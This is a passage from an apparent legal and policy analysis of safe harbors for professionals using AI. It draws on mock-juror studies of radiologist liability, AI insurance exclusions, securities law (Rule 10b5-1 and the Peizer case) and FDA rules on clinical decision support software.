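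Germany is a useful comparison because its courts rely on experts they appoint themselves. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, who were on average 0.67 points more forgiving than American laypeople. The physicians rated accepting the AI's advice as about equally reasonable whether or not the dose was standard.

These results count against one common argument for safe harbors, that fear of lawsuits keeps doctors from using AI. Where a hospital already uses the software, jurors seem to judge doctors more favorably if they follow its advice. The studies cannot show whether a hospital would be safer from lawsuits without the software, because every fictional physician had received AI advice.

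Radiologists who disagree with AI face a more serious problem. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with two cases in which a radiologist missed something, a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one there was no AI. In the others, the AI either found the problem or missed it too, with or without information about how often it makes mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

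- Without AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient.
- When the AI also missed the bleed, half did.
- When the AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not, nearly three-quarters did.

When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly marks a scan as clear reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow matters, in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the design. All 282 participants read that AI had correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist had found no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the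 result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

The second read cut the radiologist's losses by 22 percentage points even though it found nothing. This is the incentive to take extra care that Craswell and Calfee modeled. A radiologist has a legal reason to read every scan twice, whether or not patients benefit enough to justify the time. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, that practices face a trade-off between reading time and liability. Grayson Baird, another member of the team, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI, causing patients unnecessary scans and anxiety.

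A safe harbor for the double read would give radiologists protection from liability that current law doesn't. Even with this more careful workflow, slightly more than half of the mock jurors thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care. The chances in the model, however, are of a radiologist paying for an error, not of a mock juror finding a breach. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle. More importantly, many injured patients never sue. If only one in ten did, and three-quarters of those won, the radiologist's chance of paying for an error would be 7.5%. That looks much closer to the lenient column than the strict one, even though the mock jurors were harsh.

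The experiments therefore cannot show whether radiologists now check too much or too little. Answering that would require data on how often patients discover AI errors and bring claims, and on how doctors perceive that risk.

### What protection costs the injured

The strongest objection to safe harbors is that they can leave losses with people like the patient with the missed tumor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), examined SB 813, a state bill that would have created a defense against injury claims if a private body had certified the AI system involved. The committee's staff objected that immunity provisions "force injured parties to absorb losses for which they are not responsible" and argued that people who cannot be sued have less reason to be careful.

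The staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer, because the defense failed only for intentional misconduct. The company would also have a reason not to investigate problems, because knowing about them could make the harm look intentional.

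That argument about care is convincing against SB 813 as first written, because the defense depended on the product's certificate and required nothing of the company using it. The argument is weaker against an approved workflow that requires the user to do something useful. In the worked example, the protected user still makes one check, whereas under lenient courts the user previously made none. The case of the self-driving company could be addressed by a rule like the one in the chest-scan statute, under which users lose protection if they ignore a known malfunction.

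The argument about losses applies to any safe harbor that defeats a claim. In the example, one check leaves $3,000 of expected harm per use, and a user with a full defense pays none of it. Yet patients as a group may still come out ahead:

| Situation | Expected harm | Amount paid to patients | Loss left with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict courts, no safe harbor | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Lenient courts, no safe harbor | $10,000 | $1,200 | $8,800 |
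| Safe harbor for one check | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Safe harbor for the useless check | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

If courts were lenient, the right safe harbor would cut patients' uncompensated losses by about two-thirds, because it would prevent so many injuries. If courts were strict, it would leave patients slightly worse off. But the patients who benefit never learn that a check protected them, while the losses fall on a few who are badly hurt. A legislator could reasonably reject the safe harbor for that reason, even where its total benefits exceed its total losses.

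Lawmakers can also offer weaker protection. SB 813's author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. If, in the worked example, a presumption reduced the chance of being found negligent after one check from 90% to 50%, the user's cost would be $2,500, compared with $3,500 for two checks. The user would therefore make one check, and half of the injured patients would be paid. The user would make the same choice at any chance below about 83%. Under lenient courts the range is much narrower, because the chance would have to fall from 10% to below about 7%.

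The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the law needs neither device because a company can already tell a court that it followed a respected standard, and the court can decide whether that was enough. Their account of current law is correct, but current law leaves in place the uncertainty that causes over- and under-checking.

### Whether the vendor can pay instead

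If a safe harbor protects only the professional, the patient can still sue the vendor. This would put the cost of errors on the company best placed to improve the software, and the company could spread that cost across all its customers by charging more.

American law makes such claims difficult. The Alabama heart-screening case showed how a vendor can point to the doctor's responsibility for the final decision. Drug companies have long had a similar argument under the learned intermediary doctrine, by which a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor rather than the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the doctrine works differently for AI that assists a clinician than for AI that advises patients directly. Legal software vendors benefit similarly. Insurance Insider reports that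 a law firm absorbs liability by reviewing the software's output before it reaches anyone else.

An approved workflow could make this worse. Because the workflow requires a professional to verify the tool's output, the vendor can more easily argue that the professional was responsible, yet the safe harbor stops the patient from suing that professional. The statute would have to state that the user's review does not excuse the vendor, or the patient could be left with nobody to sue.

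The rules for dividing damages can also leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a jury finds a radiologist 60% at fault and a vendor 40% at fault for a patient's $1,000,000 injury. Under joint and several liability, the patient can normally collect the full amount from either. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so if the radiologist is immune, the patient may collect just $400,000. Some states limit this loss. Utah, for example, redistributes the shares of immune parties among the others if those shares total less than 40%, but that would not help this patient because the radiologist's share is 60%.

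Jurors may assign the vendor a smaller share of the fault than expected. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI. The accidents included a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data, but none was a malpractice case. About 36% of participants put some blame on the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the user or the victim, even though all of it could have gone to the company behind the system. Much of that shift came from everyone's share growing in proportion, but in 26 judgments the user or victim received more than a proportional share.

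The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon make claims against vendors easier. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. As Nguyen and colleagues note, no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI. Under the directive, the manufacturer also owes the victim no less when someone else contributed to the harm. When the software is defective, a safe harbor for radiologists would therefore take less away from patients in Europe than in the United States.

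That condition matters because a tool can be wrong without being defective. If chest-scan software misses three tumors in a thousand, performs as well as anything available and comes with a clear warning, a court may find that it isn't defective. The three patients would then have no claim against the vendor and, under a full safe harbor, none against the radiologist. Clients of lawyers and accountants are even less protected, since the directive covers death, injury, property damage and some data loss, but not purely financial loss.

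### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory malpractice insurance would not compensate these patients, because liability insurance pays only what the insured professional legally owes, and a professional with a complete defense owes nothing. Compulsory insurance would help only if the policy paid the patient directly, whoever was at fault, or if the safe harbor were weak enough for some claims to succeed.

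It would help more when a patient wins against a professional who has no money and no cover for AI errors. Insurers have started to write AI exclusions. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three from ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. They remove cover for certain harms arising from generative AI, but they apply to commercial general liability policies, which are separate from malpractice cover. They may also have little effect on chest-scan software that only classifies images.

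An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 is more relevant to professionals because it applies to several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which accountants, architects and many lawyers buy. It excludes claims over the use of AI and even over failing to notice AI-generated content from someone else. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another insurer's exclusion, which applies to claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence." Under that wording, a lawyer who used a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a negligently drafted contract might lose cover for the whole claim.

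AI exclusions do not yet seem to be common in malpractice policies. In October 2025 an executive of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion. A broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* says the vast majority of law firm policies have none either, although brokers cited by Insurance Insider have seen a few sweeping exclusions and expect more. A policy without an exclusion may still not cover errors involving AI. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that an insurer could argue that a lawyer who relied on unchecked AI output never provided a "professional service".

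Insurers could create something close to a safe harbor by covering AI errors only when the professional has followed a specified workflow. The professional would know in advance what a mistake would cost, and the patient would keep the right to sue and have an insurer to collect from. But a patient whose doctor skipped the workflow could be left suing someone with no coverage for the error.

A no-fault fund would pay people whom neither the professional nor the vendor has to compensate. The best-known American model is the vaccine injury program that Congress created in 1986. It pays injured people from a tax on each dose, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The program presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in an official table and appears within a set time. In exchange, the law restricts lawsuits against manufacturers.

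In the worked example, a levy of $3,000 on each use of the AI tool would pay for all the harm that remains after one check. If users paid the levy regardless of how much they checked, one check would still be their cheapest option. The levy would also discourage uses that are worth less than they cost society. With a safe harbor alone, each use costs society $4,000 in total, but the professional pays only $1,000 of that and so would use the tool for a task where it was worth only $2,000. With the levy, the professional would pay the full $4,000.

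Deciding whom to pay would be the hard part. Vaccines usually go to healthy people, so an injury on the compensation program's list stands out when it appears soon afterwards. A patient whose tumor was missed was already ill, and a client whose lawyer missed a precedent may have had a hopeless appeal anyway. They would not have to prove negligence, but they would still need much of the expert evidence on causation that makes malpractice cases slow and expensive.

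## Securities law: protected forecasts and trading plans

The economic case for safe harbors depends on two assumptions, that lawmakers protect a useful check and that people actually carry it out. American securities law has two safe harbors, one for companies' forecasts and one for share sales by executives, that are old enough to show what happens when either assumption fails.

### Forecasts under the 1995 Act

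If a company predicts 10% growth and achieves 2%, investors who bought its shares may sue, alleging that the forecast was fraudulent. Many companies avoided making forecasts because of that risk, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress* (1996). Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which includes a safe harbor for "forward-looking statements," such as projections of revenue or earnings, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them.

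The Act's text in the U.S. Code offers two main routes to protection:

- **Warnings:** the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the real results differ.
- **No proven knowledge:** the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If a company made the statement, the investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge.

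A company needs only one of these. Read literally, the Act protects a chief executive who knows that a forecast is false, provided the warnings are good. It also protects a chief executive who is reckless but honest, even without warnings.

The protection also works early in a lawsuit, because a judge can read the forecast alongside the warnings and dismiss the case. If the company seeks summary judgment under the safe harbor, the Act pauses most discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. Discovery is expensive, so ending the case early helps even a company that would have won at trial.

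The safe harbor blocks only private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still sue over a false forecast. Congress also excluded forecasts in initial public offerings, takeover offers and formal financial statements, and forecasts by companies that issue penny stock or have recently broken the antifraud rules. Many of these exclusions make sense because investors have little history to compare the forecast with, or because managers have a strong motive to mislead.

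The Act seems to have achieved its main purpose. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, studied 523 hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the Act, more of them issued sales and earnings forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, as one would expect if the safe harbor caused it, though the technology boom could explain part of the increase. Lawsuits continued, and Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes both projections and the suits that follow failed ones as routine.

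### The dispute over boilerplate warnings

The Act does not define "meaningful," and companies have an incentive to publish a long list of standard risks and never revise it. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to dismiss a case against Baxter, a medical products company that had missed its forecasts after publishing such warnings. The judges could not tell without seeing internal documents whether Baxter had warned about the risks it considered most important at the time.

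This reasoning made it harder for companies to get lawsuits dismissed before discovery. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarized the decision as allowing investors to get discovery unless the company had named the specific risk that later materialized. Some commentators predicted that companies would stop making forecasts, but the firm's article, written within a few years of the ruling, found that these fears had not come true.

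In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a New York appeals court ruled for the company even though it found the company's warnings too vague to count as meaningful. American Express had told investors in May 2001 that it expected much lower losses on its risky bonds for the rest of the year, and two months later it announced a charge of more than $800 million. The investors lost because they had not alleged facts showing that the company's executives knew the statement was false.

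Companies therefore have more reason to make their warnings long than to make them informative. SEC Chair Paul Atkins has called risk disclosures "written by lawyers for lawyers." According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, he blames legal teams that list generic hazards, such as natural disasters, to qualify for safe harbors. One of his suggestions is a shared list of general risks that companies would not have to repeat.

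*SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reported in February that Atkins also wants to consider a new safe harbor for companies that say nothing about how highly publicized events affect them, though this was an idea rather than a proposed rule. In May 2026, the SEC formally proposed extending "communication safe harbors" to more companies as part of a plan for share offerings, described in *SEC Proposes Rules to Reform Registered Offering Framework* (Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues, 2026).

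A safe harbor for AI could easily produce the same kind of boilerplate. If the condition were a warning to clients, a law firm could meet it by adding a sentence about AI errors to every letter, without checking whether any citations were invented.

### Trading plans under Rule 10b5-1

Rule 10b5-1 is closer to an approved workflow, because it protects people who follow a specified procedure. Executives receive much of their pay in shares and often learn important news before the public does. Insider trading law forbids them to trade while they are aware of such news, called material nonpublic information, even if they are selling for an unrelated reason, such as to pay for a house. Without the rule, some executives would rarely find a safe day to sell.

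The SEC issued the rule in 2000 to solve this problem. An executive who adopts a written trading plan before learning the news has an affirmative defense for trades made under it afterwards. For example, an executive might instruct a broker in January to sell 5,000 shares on the first trading day of every month, then learn in March that the company is about to lose its largest customer. The defense covers the April sale because the executive decided on it before learning the bad news.

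The plan must specify the amount, price and date of each trade, include a formula for setting them, or leave those decisions to someone who does not have the inside information. The executive must adopt the plan in good faith, and the trade must follow it.

The original rule set no minimum wait between adopting a plan and selling, so an executive could adopt one on Monday and sell on Tuesday. It allowed single-trade plans and several plans at once. Executives could also cancel a plan at any time, even because of inside information. According to Mondaq, the SEC reasoned that there could be no securities fraud without a trade.

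*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) explains how valuable this right to cancel could be. A drug company executive schedules a sale of shares for just before the results of a clinical trial. If the executive learns that the drug works, they cancel the sale and sell later at a higher price; if they learn that it doesn't, they let the sale go ahead before the shares fall.

### Evidence of gaming

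The accounting researcher Alan Jagolinzer did the earliest large study. A December 2006 draft covered more than 100,000 plan trades by over 3,000 executives at almost 1,250 companies. Mondaq reports that these trades beat the market by more than 6% over six months, compared with 1.9% for colleagues who traded without plans. (A sale beats the market if the shares then underperform it.) The published version, *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (Jagolinzer 2009), found that plan sales tended to follow good company performance and precede bad performance.

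Other researchers disagreed. Sen found no meaningful abnormal returns after plan sales reported between January 2003 and June 2006, and argued that the usual way of averaging returns had biased the earlier results. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) studied 13,930 sales by 1,629 chief executives between 2013 and 2020 and concluded that plan trades were generally less opportunistic than trades outside plans.

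Larcker and colleagues had better data on this question, because they knew when executives had adopted their plans. Their sample contained 20,595 plans used by 10,123 executives at 2,140 companies, with $105.3 billion of sales between January 2016 and May 2020. They compared how the shares performed against others in the same industry over the six months after a sale, and found three warning signs: a short wait between adopting the plan and selling, a plan with only a single trade, and a sale before the next earnings announcement.

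| Feature of the plan | Share of plans | Performance after the sale, relative to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| First sale within 30 days of adoption | 14% | 2.5% worse |
| First sale 30 to 60 days after adoption | 25% | 1.5% worse |
| Only one sale | 49% | Up to 4% worse |
| First sale before that quarter's earnings announcement | 38% | 2% to 3% worse |

When executives waited more than 60 days, the pattern disappeared for first sales overall, although executives with single-trade plans still avoided losses. This may explain much of the disagreement. If most executives use their plans honestly, an average across all plans can look harmless even while a minority abuse the rule. Larcker and colleagues caution that their figures cannot prove that any particular trade was improper. But an executive without inside information has no obvious way to sell consistently before bad news, and a longer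 wait should reduce that advantage only if it came from information that goes stale.

### The 2022 repairs

The SEC amended the rule in December 2022. The current text, in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, adds these conditions:

- **Waiting period:** directors and officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan. They must also wait until two business days after the company reports its results for that quarter, but never more than 120 days in total. Most other insiders must wait 30 days. Changing the amount, price or timing of trades counts as adopting a new plan.
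- **Certification:** directors and officers must state in the plan that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith.
- **Continuing good faith:** insiders must act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts, as well as when they adopt it.
- **Number of plans:** insiders generally may not have overlapping plans, and may use only one single-trade plan in any 12 months.

Each quarter, companies must also disclose when directors and officers adopt or end plans, and insiders must mark plan trades on the forms they use to report them.

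Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, found that the share of plan sales within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. That mostly shows executives obeyed a clear rule. More importantly, they became less likely to sell under plans before disappointing earnings, and their companies' shares no longer fell as much after a sale. These measures also improved for sales outside plans, which suggests something else may have changed at the same time, but they improved more for plan sales.

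The share of insider sales made under plans fell only from 52.5% to 50.3%, although critics had predicted that executives would abandon plans and sell without them. The insiders most likely to have abused plans, those who had previously sold soon after adopting them, cut their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than other insiders. They made about as many sales outside plans as before, so they do not seem to have moved their trades there, but those sales still looked opportunistic.

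The fixes also made share prices somewhat less efficient at the most affected companies, perhaps because well-timed insider sales had carried information to the market. The right to cancel a plan remains a weakness. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after insiders ended their plans, which is consistent with insiders canceling sales when they expect good news.

Another SEC proposal could weaken the waiting period. On May 5, 2026, the agency proposed letting companies report results every six months instead of every quarter, according to Paul, Weiss. An executive might adopt a plan on March 15, already suspecting that the first quarter will be poor. With quarterly reports, the company publishes those results in May, and sales under the plan cannot begin until mid-June. With half-yearly reports, investors might not see the results until August, yet the 120-day limit would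 allow sales to begin in mid-July. The SEC would need to change the limit to close the gap. The agency warned in its proposal that less frequent reports could increase worries about insider trading, according to Bloomberg Government's *Insider Trading Anxiety Muddles SEC’s Semiannual Reporting Push* (2026).

### The Peizer case

The first criminal prosecution based entirely on trading plans was of Terren Peizer, who ran the health care company Ontrak. In May 2021 Peizer learned that Ontrak's largest customer had serious doubts about continuing its contract. "What a nightmare," he texted on May 1, according to Fortune (2025). A few days later he approached a broker, who required a 30-day wait before any sale.

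Peizer found another broker that did not require a wait, although Global Relay reports that one of the broker's employees emailed on May 10 to say that waiting 30 days was "industry best practice." Peizer began selling the trading day after adopting the plan. In August, soon after Ontrak's negotiator said that the customer would probably leave, Peizer adopted a second plan and again began selling the next trading day. Six days after Peizer adopted that plan, Ontrak announced that it had lost the customer, and its shares fell by more than 44%.

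A jury convicted Peizer of securities fraud and insider trading in June 2024. A year later the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, fined him $5.25 million and ordered him to forfeit more than $12.7 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*.

None of that punishment remains in force, except any fine or restitution already paid. Peizer appealed, arguing that the jury had lacked key instructions about intent, as Daily Journal's *Ontrak CEO cites flawed jury instructions, seeks reversal* (2025) reported. President Trump fully pardoned him in January 2026. In March the judge dismissed the judgment and vacated the forfeiture order, according to Peizer's lawyers, King & Spalding (2026). The SEC agreed in August to drop its civil case permanently. The pardon ended the prosecution before an appeals court could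 decide how the good faith condition applies.

Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, considers a repeat of these facts unlikely now that executives must wait 90 days. That is clearly right about the August plan, since the bad news came out within a week, but less certain about the May plan. If Peizer had adopted the May plan on May 10, a 90-day wait would have ended on August 8, eleven days before the announcement. Depending on when Ontrak published its quarterly results, the plan might have sold shares before the announcement. The rule would still have denied Peizer the defense because Peizer already had the information, but prosecutors would have had to prove what Peizer knew.

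### Lessons for an AI workflow

Peizer had the right paperwork: a written plan, an outside broker and, according to a lawyer's statement quoted by Global Relay, approval from Ontrak's own compliance officer. A doctor or lawyer could likewise have a complete file and an employer's approval without having checked anything. Whether that matters depends on the type of evidence each condition requires:

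| Evidence required | Securities example | Example for a radiologist using AI |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Warnings beside a forecast, or a signed certification | Signing a statement that the radiologist reviewed the AI's result |
| A recorded event | A 90-day wait | A log showing that the radiologist entered a reading before seeing the AI's result |
| A state of mind | Good faith, or having no inside information | Not knowing that the software was malfunctioning |

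Documents like the trading plan certification take little time to produce. The SEC estimates that about 8,700 people spend 1.5 hours each a year on the certification, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Renews Insider Trading Plan Confirmation Process* (2026). A false certification can help a prosecutor prove bad faith later, but the requirement to sign one does little to stop someone who is willing to lie.

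A state-of-mind test can catch someone who has followed every written step, but it is slow and expensive. Peizer's case required a ten-day trial, and the verdict came almost three years after the sales. The test also makes the safe harbor less certain for honest people, who cannot easily know in advance whether a court will believe them. An AI workflow still needs such a test, like the chest-scan statute's exception for known malfunctions, for rare and serious cases.

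The most successful repair to Rule 10b5-1, a waiting period before trading, avoided much of this difficulty. No one has to determine what an executive knew, because most inside information becomes public or loses its value during the wait. Similarly, software for chest scans could hide its result until the radiologist had entered a reading, so that the AI could not influence that first reading. Asking radiologists to certify that they used independent judgment would encourage them to sign as a matter of routine.

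Some radiologists might still enter "normal" for every scan without looking. A regulator could find them by comparing their first readings with later diagnoses, but only if someone had kept the data. The SEC lacked comparable data on trading plans for most of the time Rule 10b5-1 has existed. Executives generally did not have to disclose their plans, and between 2016 and 2019 companies and executives filed 99% of the relevant sale notices on paper. The SEC destroyed the paper notices after 90 days, so Larcker and colleagues had to buy their data from a business that had scanned them before then.

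That secrecy helps explain why the rule took so long to fix. Jagolinzer had evidence of abuse by the end of 2006, and the SEC had been worried since at least 2007, according to The Irish Times' *Lax rules are allowing corporate fat cats to dump stock*. The Wall Street Journal reported similar problems in 2012. The SEC's chair did not call for a waiting period until 2020, and the final amendment came 22 years after the original rule and 16 years after Jagolinzer's draft. The SEC could make that change without a vote in Congress, but changing a workflow written into a statute would require new legislation. Lawmakers could shorten the delay in fixing an AI safe harbor by requiring professionals who use it to report, from the day it takes effect, their first readings, the AI's results and any errors discovered later.

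## Medical device law: software a doctor can check, and approved changes

American medical device law can shorten such delays by letting a manufacturer get permission for a series of software updates before making any of them. It also exempts some software from regulation and stops some injured patients from suing manufacturers. These protections cover only the company behind the product. A doctor who uses the product can still face a malpractice claim, which is easy to miss when a vendor advertises its software as "FDA cleared."

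### Decision-support software that Congress exempted

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device even if it runs on an ordinary computer. Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and for most products that carry real risk they need the agency's permission before selling. In December 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and it has four criteria:

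1. The developer does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. The software displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
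4. The developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion comes close to the idea of an approved workflow, since Congress made the exemption depend on whether a qualified person could check the software. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends and makes possible. If doctors at a hospital accepted every recommendation without checking it, the developer would not lose the exemption for that reason alone.

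As a safeguard, Congress let the FDA bring a particular type of exempt software back under regulation if the agency finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but the FDA must first publish a proposed order and take comments.

### One answer or a list of options

The FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets the criteria. The guidance does not bind courts, but developers follow it closely because the agency decides whom to pursue.

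Under the 2022 version's narrow reading of the third criterion, software qualified if it gave the doctor a list of options, but not if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment. The main reason was automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, which the agency thought more likely when the doctor sees a single answer. The agency also excluded software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry doesn't have time to review the suggestion.

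According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee argued that the FDA had added conditions with arguably no basis in the statute. The critics have a good textual case, because the statute covers "recommendations" and does not require several at a time. The FDA's concern about automation bias is reasonable, but requiring a list of options is a clumsy remedy when only one treatment makes sense, because the developer has to add worse ones.

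The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026. Under the main change, which the American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) quotes, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

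That wording suits software with a narrow job, such as recommending the one accepted antibiotic for a particular infection. It suits a general assistant much less well, because a developer can't know in advance which of a doctor's questions will have only one appropriate answer. Often the doctor wants to find out whether there is only one.

The change is also only a promise not to enforce, so single-answer software may still legally be a device. The hospital association asked the FDA to make the change permanent in its guidance, but the agency could revise that guidance too. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the January revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They add that the commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance never specifically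 mentions AI.

### The chest scan and the text assistant

Chest-scan software analyzes a medical image, so it fails the first criterion under either version of the guidance and is a device no matter how easily a radiologist could check its result.

A text-based diagnostic assistant has a better chance. Suppose a doctor types in a patient's symptoms, history and test results, and the assistant suggests three possible diagnoses. For each one it cites a clinical guideline and points to the relevant findings in the record.

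| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a chest scan as clear | Device | Device |
| Gives a doctor several diagnoses from written notes, with a basis the doctor can review | Exempt | Exempt |
| Gives a doctor the only clinically appropriate treatment, with a basis the doctor can review | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Gives a doctor one of several appropriate treatments | Device | Device |
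| Gives the same advice directly to a patient | Device | Device |

The hardest condition for the text assistant to meet is "with a basis the doctor can review." The 2022 guidance recommended that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they built it on and how well it performed in testing. A language model can also write out reasons for each answer, but it may not have used those reasons to reach the answer. On a strict reading, the basis is the calculation over billions of numbers that produced the answer. No doctor can review that calculation, so no language model would qualify.

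On a looser reading, the criterion is met if the doctor can judge the recommendation from the evidence the software provides. This reading fits the criterion's purpose better. A doctor who opens the guideline and compares it with the record has really checked the recommendation, however the model produced it. But a fluent, wrong explanation may satisfy a doctor who doesn't open the guideline. The assistant may also leave out a finding that counts against its answer, and checking its citations won't reveal the omission.

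The exemption also has drawbacks for the doctor. The FDA doesn't have to review exempt software before doctors use it, so a doctor who relies on it cannot cite an official review as evidence of reasonable care. The fourth criterion could also help the patient's lawyer. If the doctor relied primarily on the software when the developer's documents said not to, the lawyer can present that as carelessness.

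### When patients cannot sue the manufacturer

Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. Manufacturers argued that the bar also blocks injury lawsuits, because a verdict that a company should have designed a product differently is in effect a new safety requirement. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument for some devices and rejected it for others, depending on how each device reached the market.

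In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she blamed a defective lead, the wire that connects the pacemaker to the heart. The lead had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Critics object that the older device may itself have been unsafe. The Supreme Court let Lohr sue because the FDA had compared the lead with earlier products but had not required any particular design, so a verdict could not contradict a federal design requirement.

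*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The catheter had premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices. To get it, the manufacturer must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The Court noted that this review takes the FDA about 1,200 hours on average, compared with the 20 hours *Lohr* had given for the average 510(k) review. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission to make changes that affect safety. The Court held, eight to one, that federal law blocked Riegel's claims that the catheter's design and label were inadequate.

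Justice Scalia's majority opinion makes an economic argument for this result. A jury sees the patient a device injured but not those it saved, so it may demand a design that is worse overall. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients and was unlikely to have taken away their right to compensation without saying so. Both arguments have merit. Congress did not set up a compensation fund for patients injured by devices, as it later did for people injured by vaccines, so injured patients bear much of the cost of protecting manufacturers from lawsuits.

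*Riegel* leaves room for claims that a manufacturer broke a federal requirement, for example by building the device differently from the approved design.

For AI, *Lohr* matters far more. The hospital association says more than 96% of AI devices came through 510(k) clearance, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A patient can therefore usually bring a design claim against the vendor of chest-scan software. The vendor may offer the clearance as evidence that it took care, but in lawsuits over pelvic mesh implants, some federal judges kept 510(k) clearance from the jury because it shows so little about safety.

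Neither ruling protects doctors. A malpractice claim concerns how the doctor used the device, and the FDA's decisions about a product do not settle that. Riegel's doctor inflated the catheter to ten atmospheres of pressure, although the label set a limit of eight. Riegel's family sued only the manufacturer, but the Court's ruling would not have stopped a claim against the doctor.

*Riegel* also means that a state safe harbor for doctors could leave some patients with nobody to sue. A state could give radiologists a full safe harbor and declare that vendors remain liable for their software. If the software had premarket approval, federal law would still block most claims against the vendor, and the state could not restore them. Few AI products have premarket approval today. A state could avoid the problem by withholding the full safe harbor whenever federal law protects the vendor.

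### Approving updates in advance

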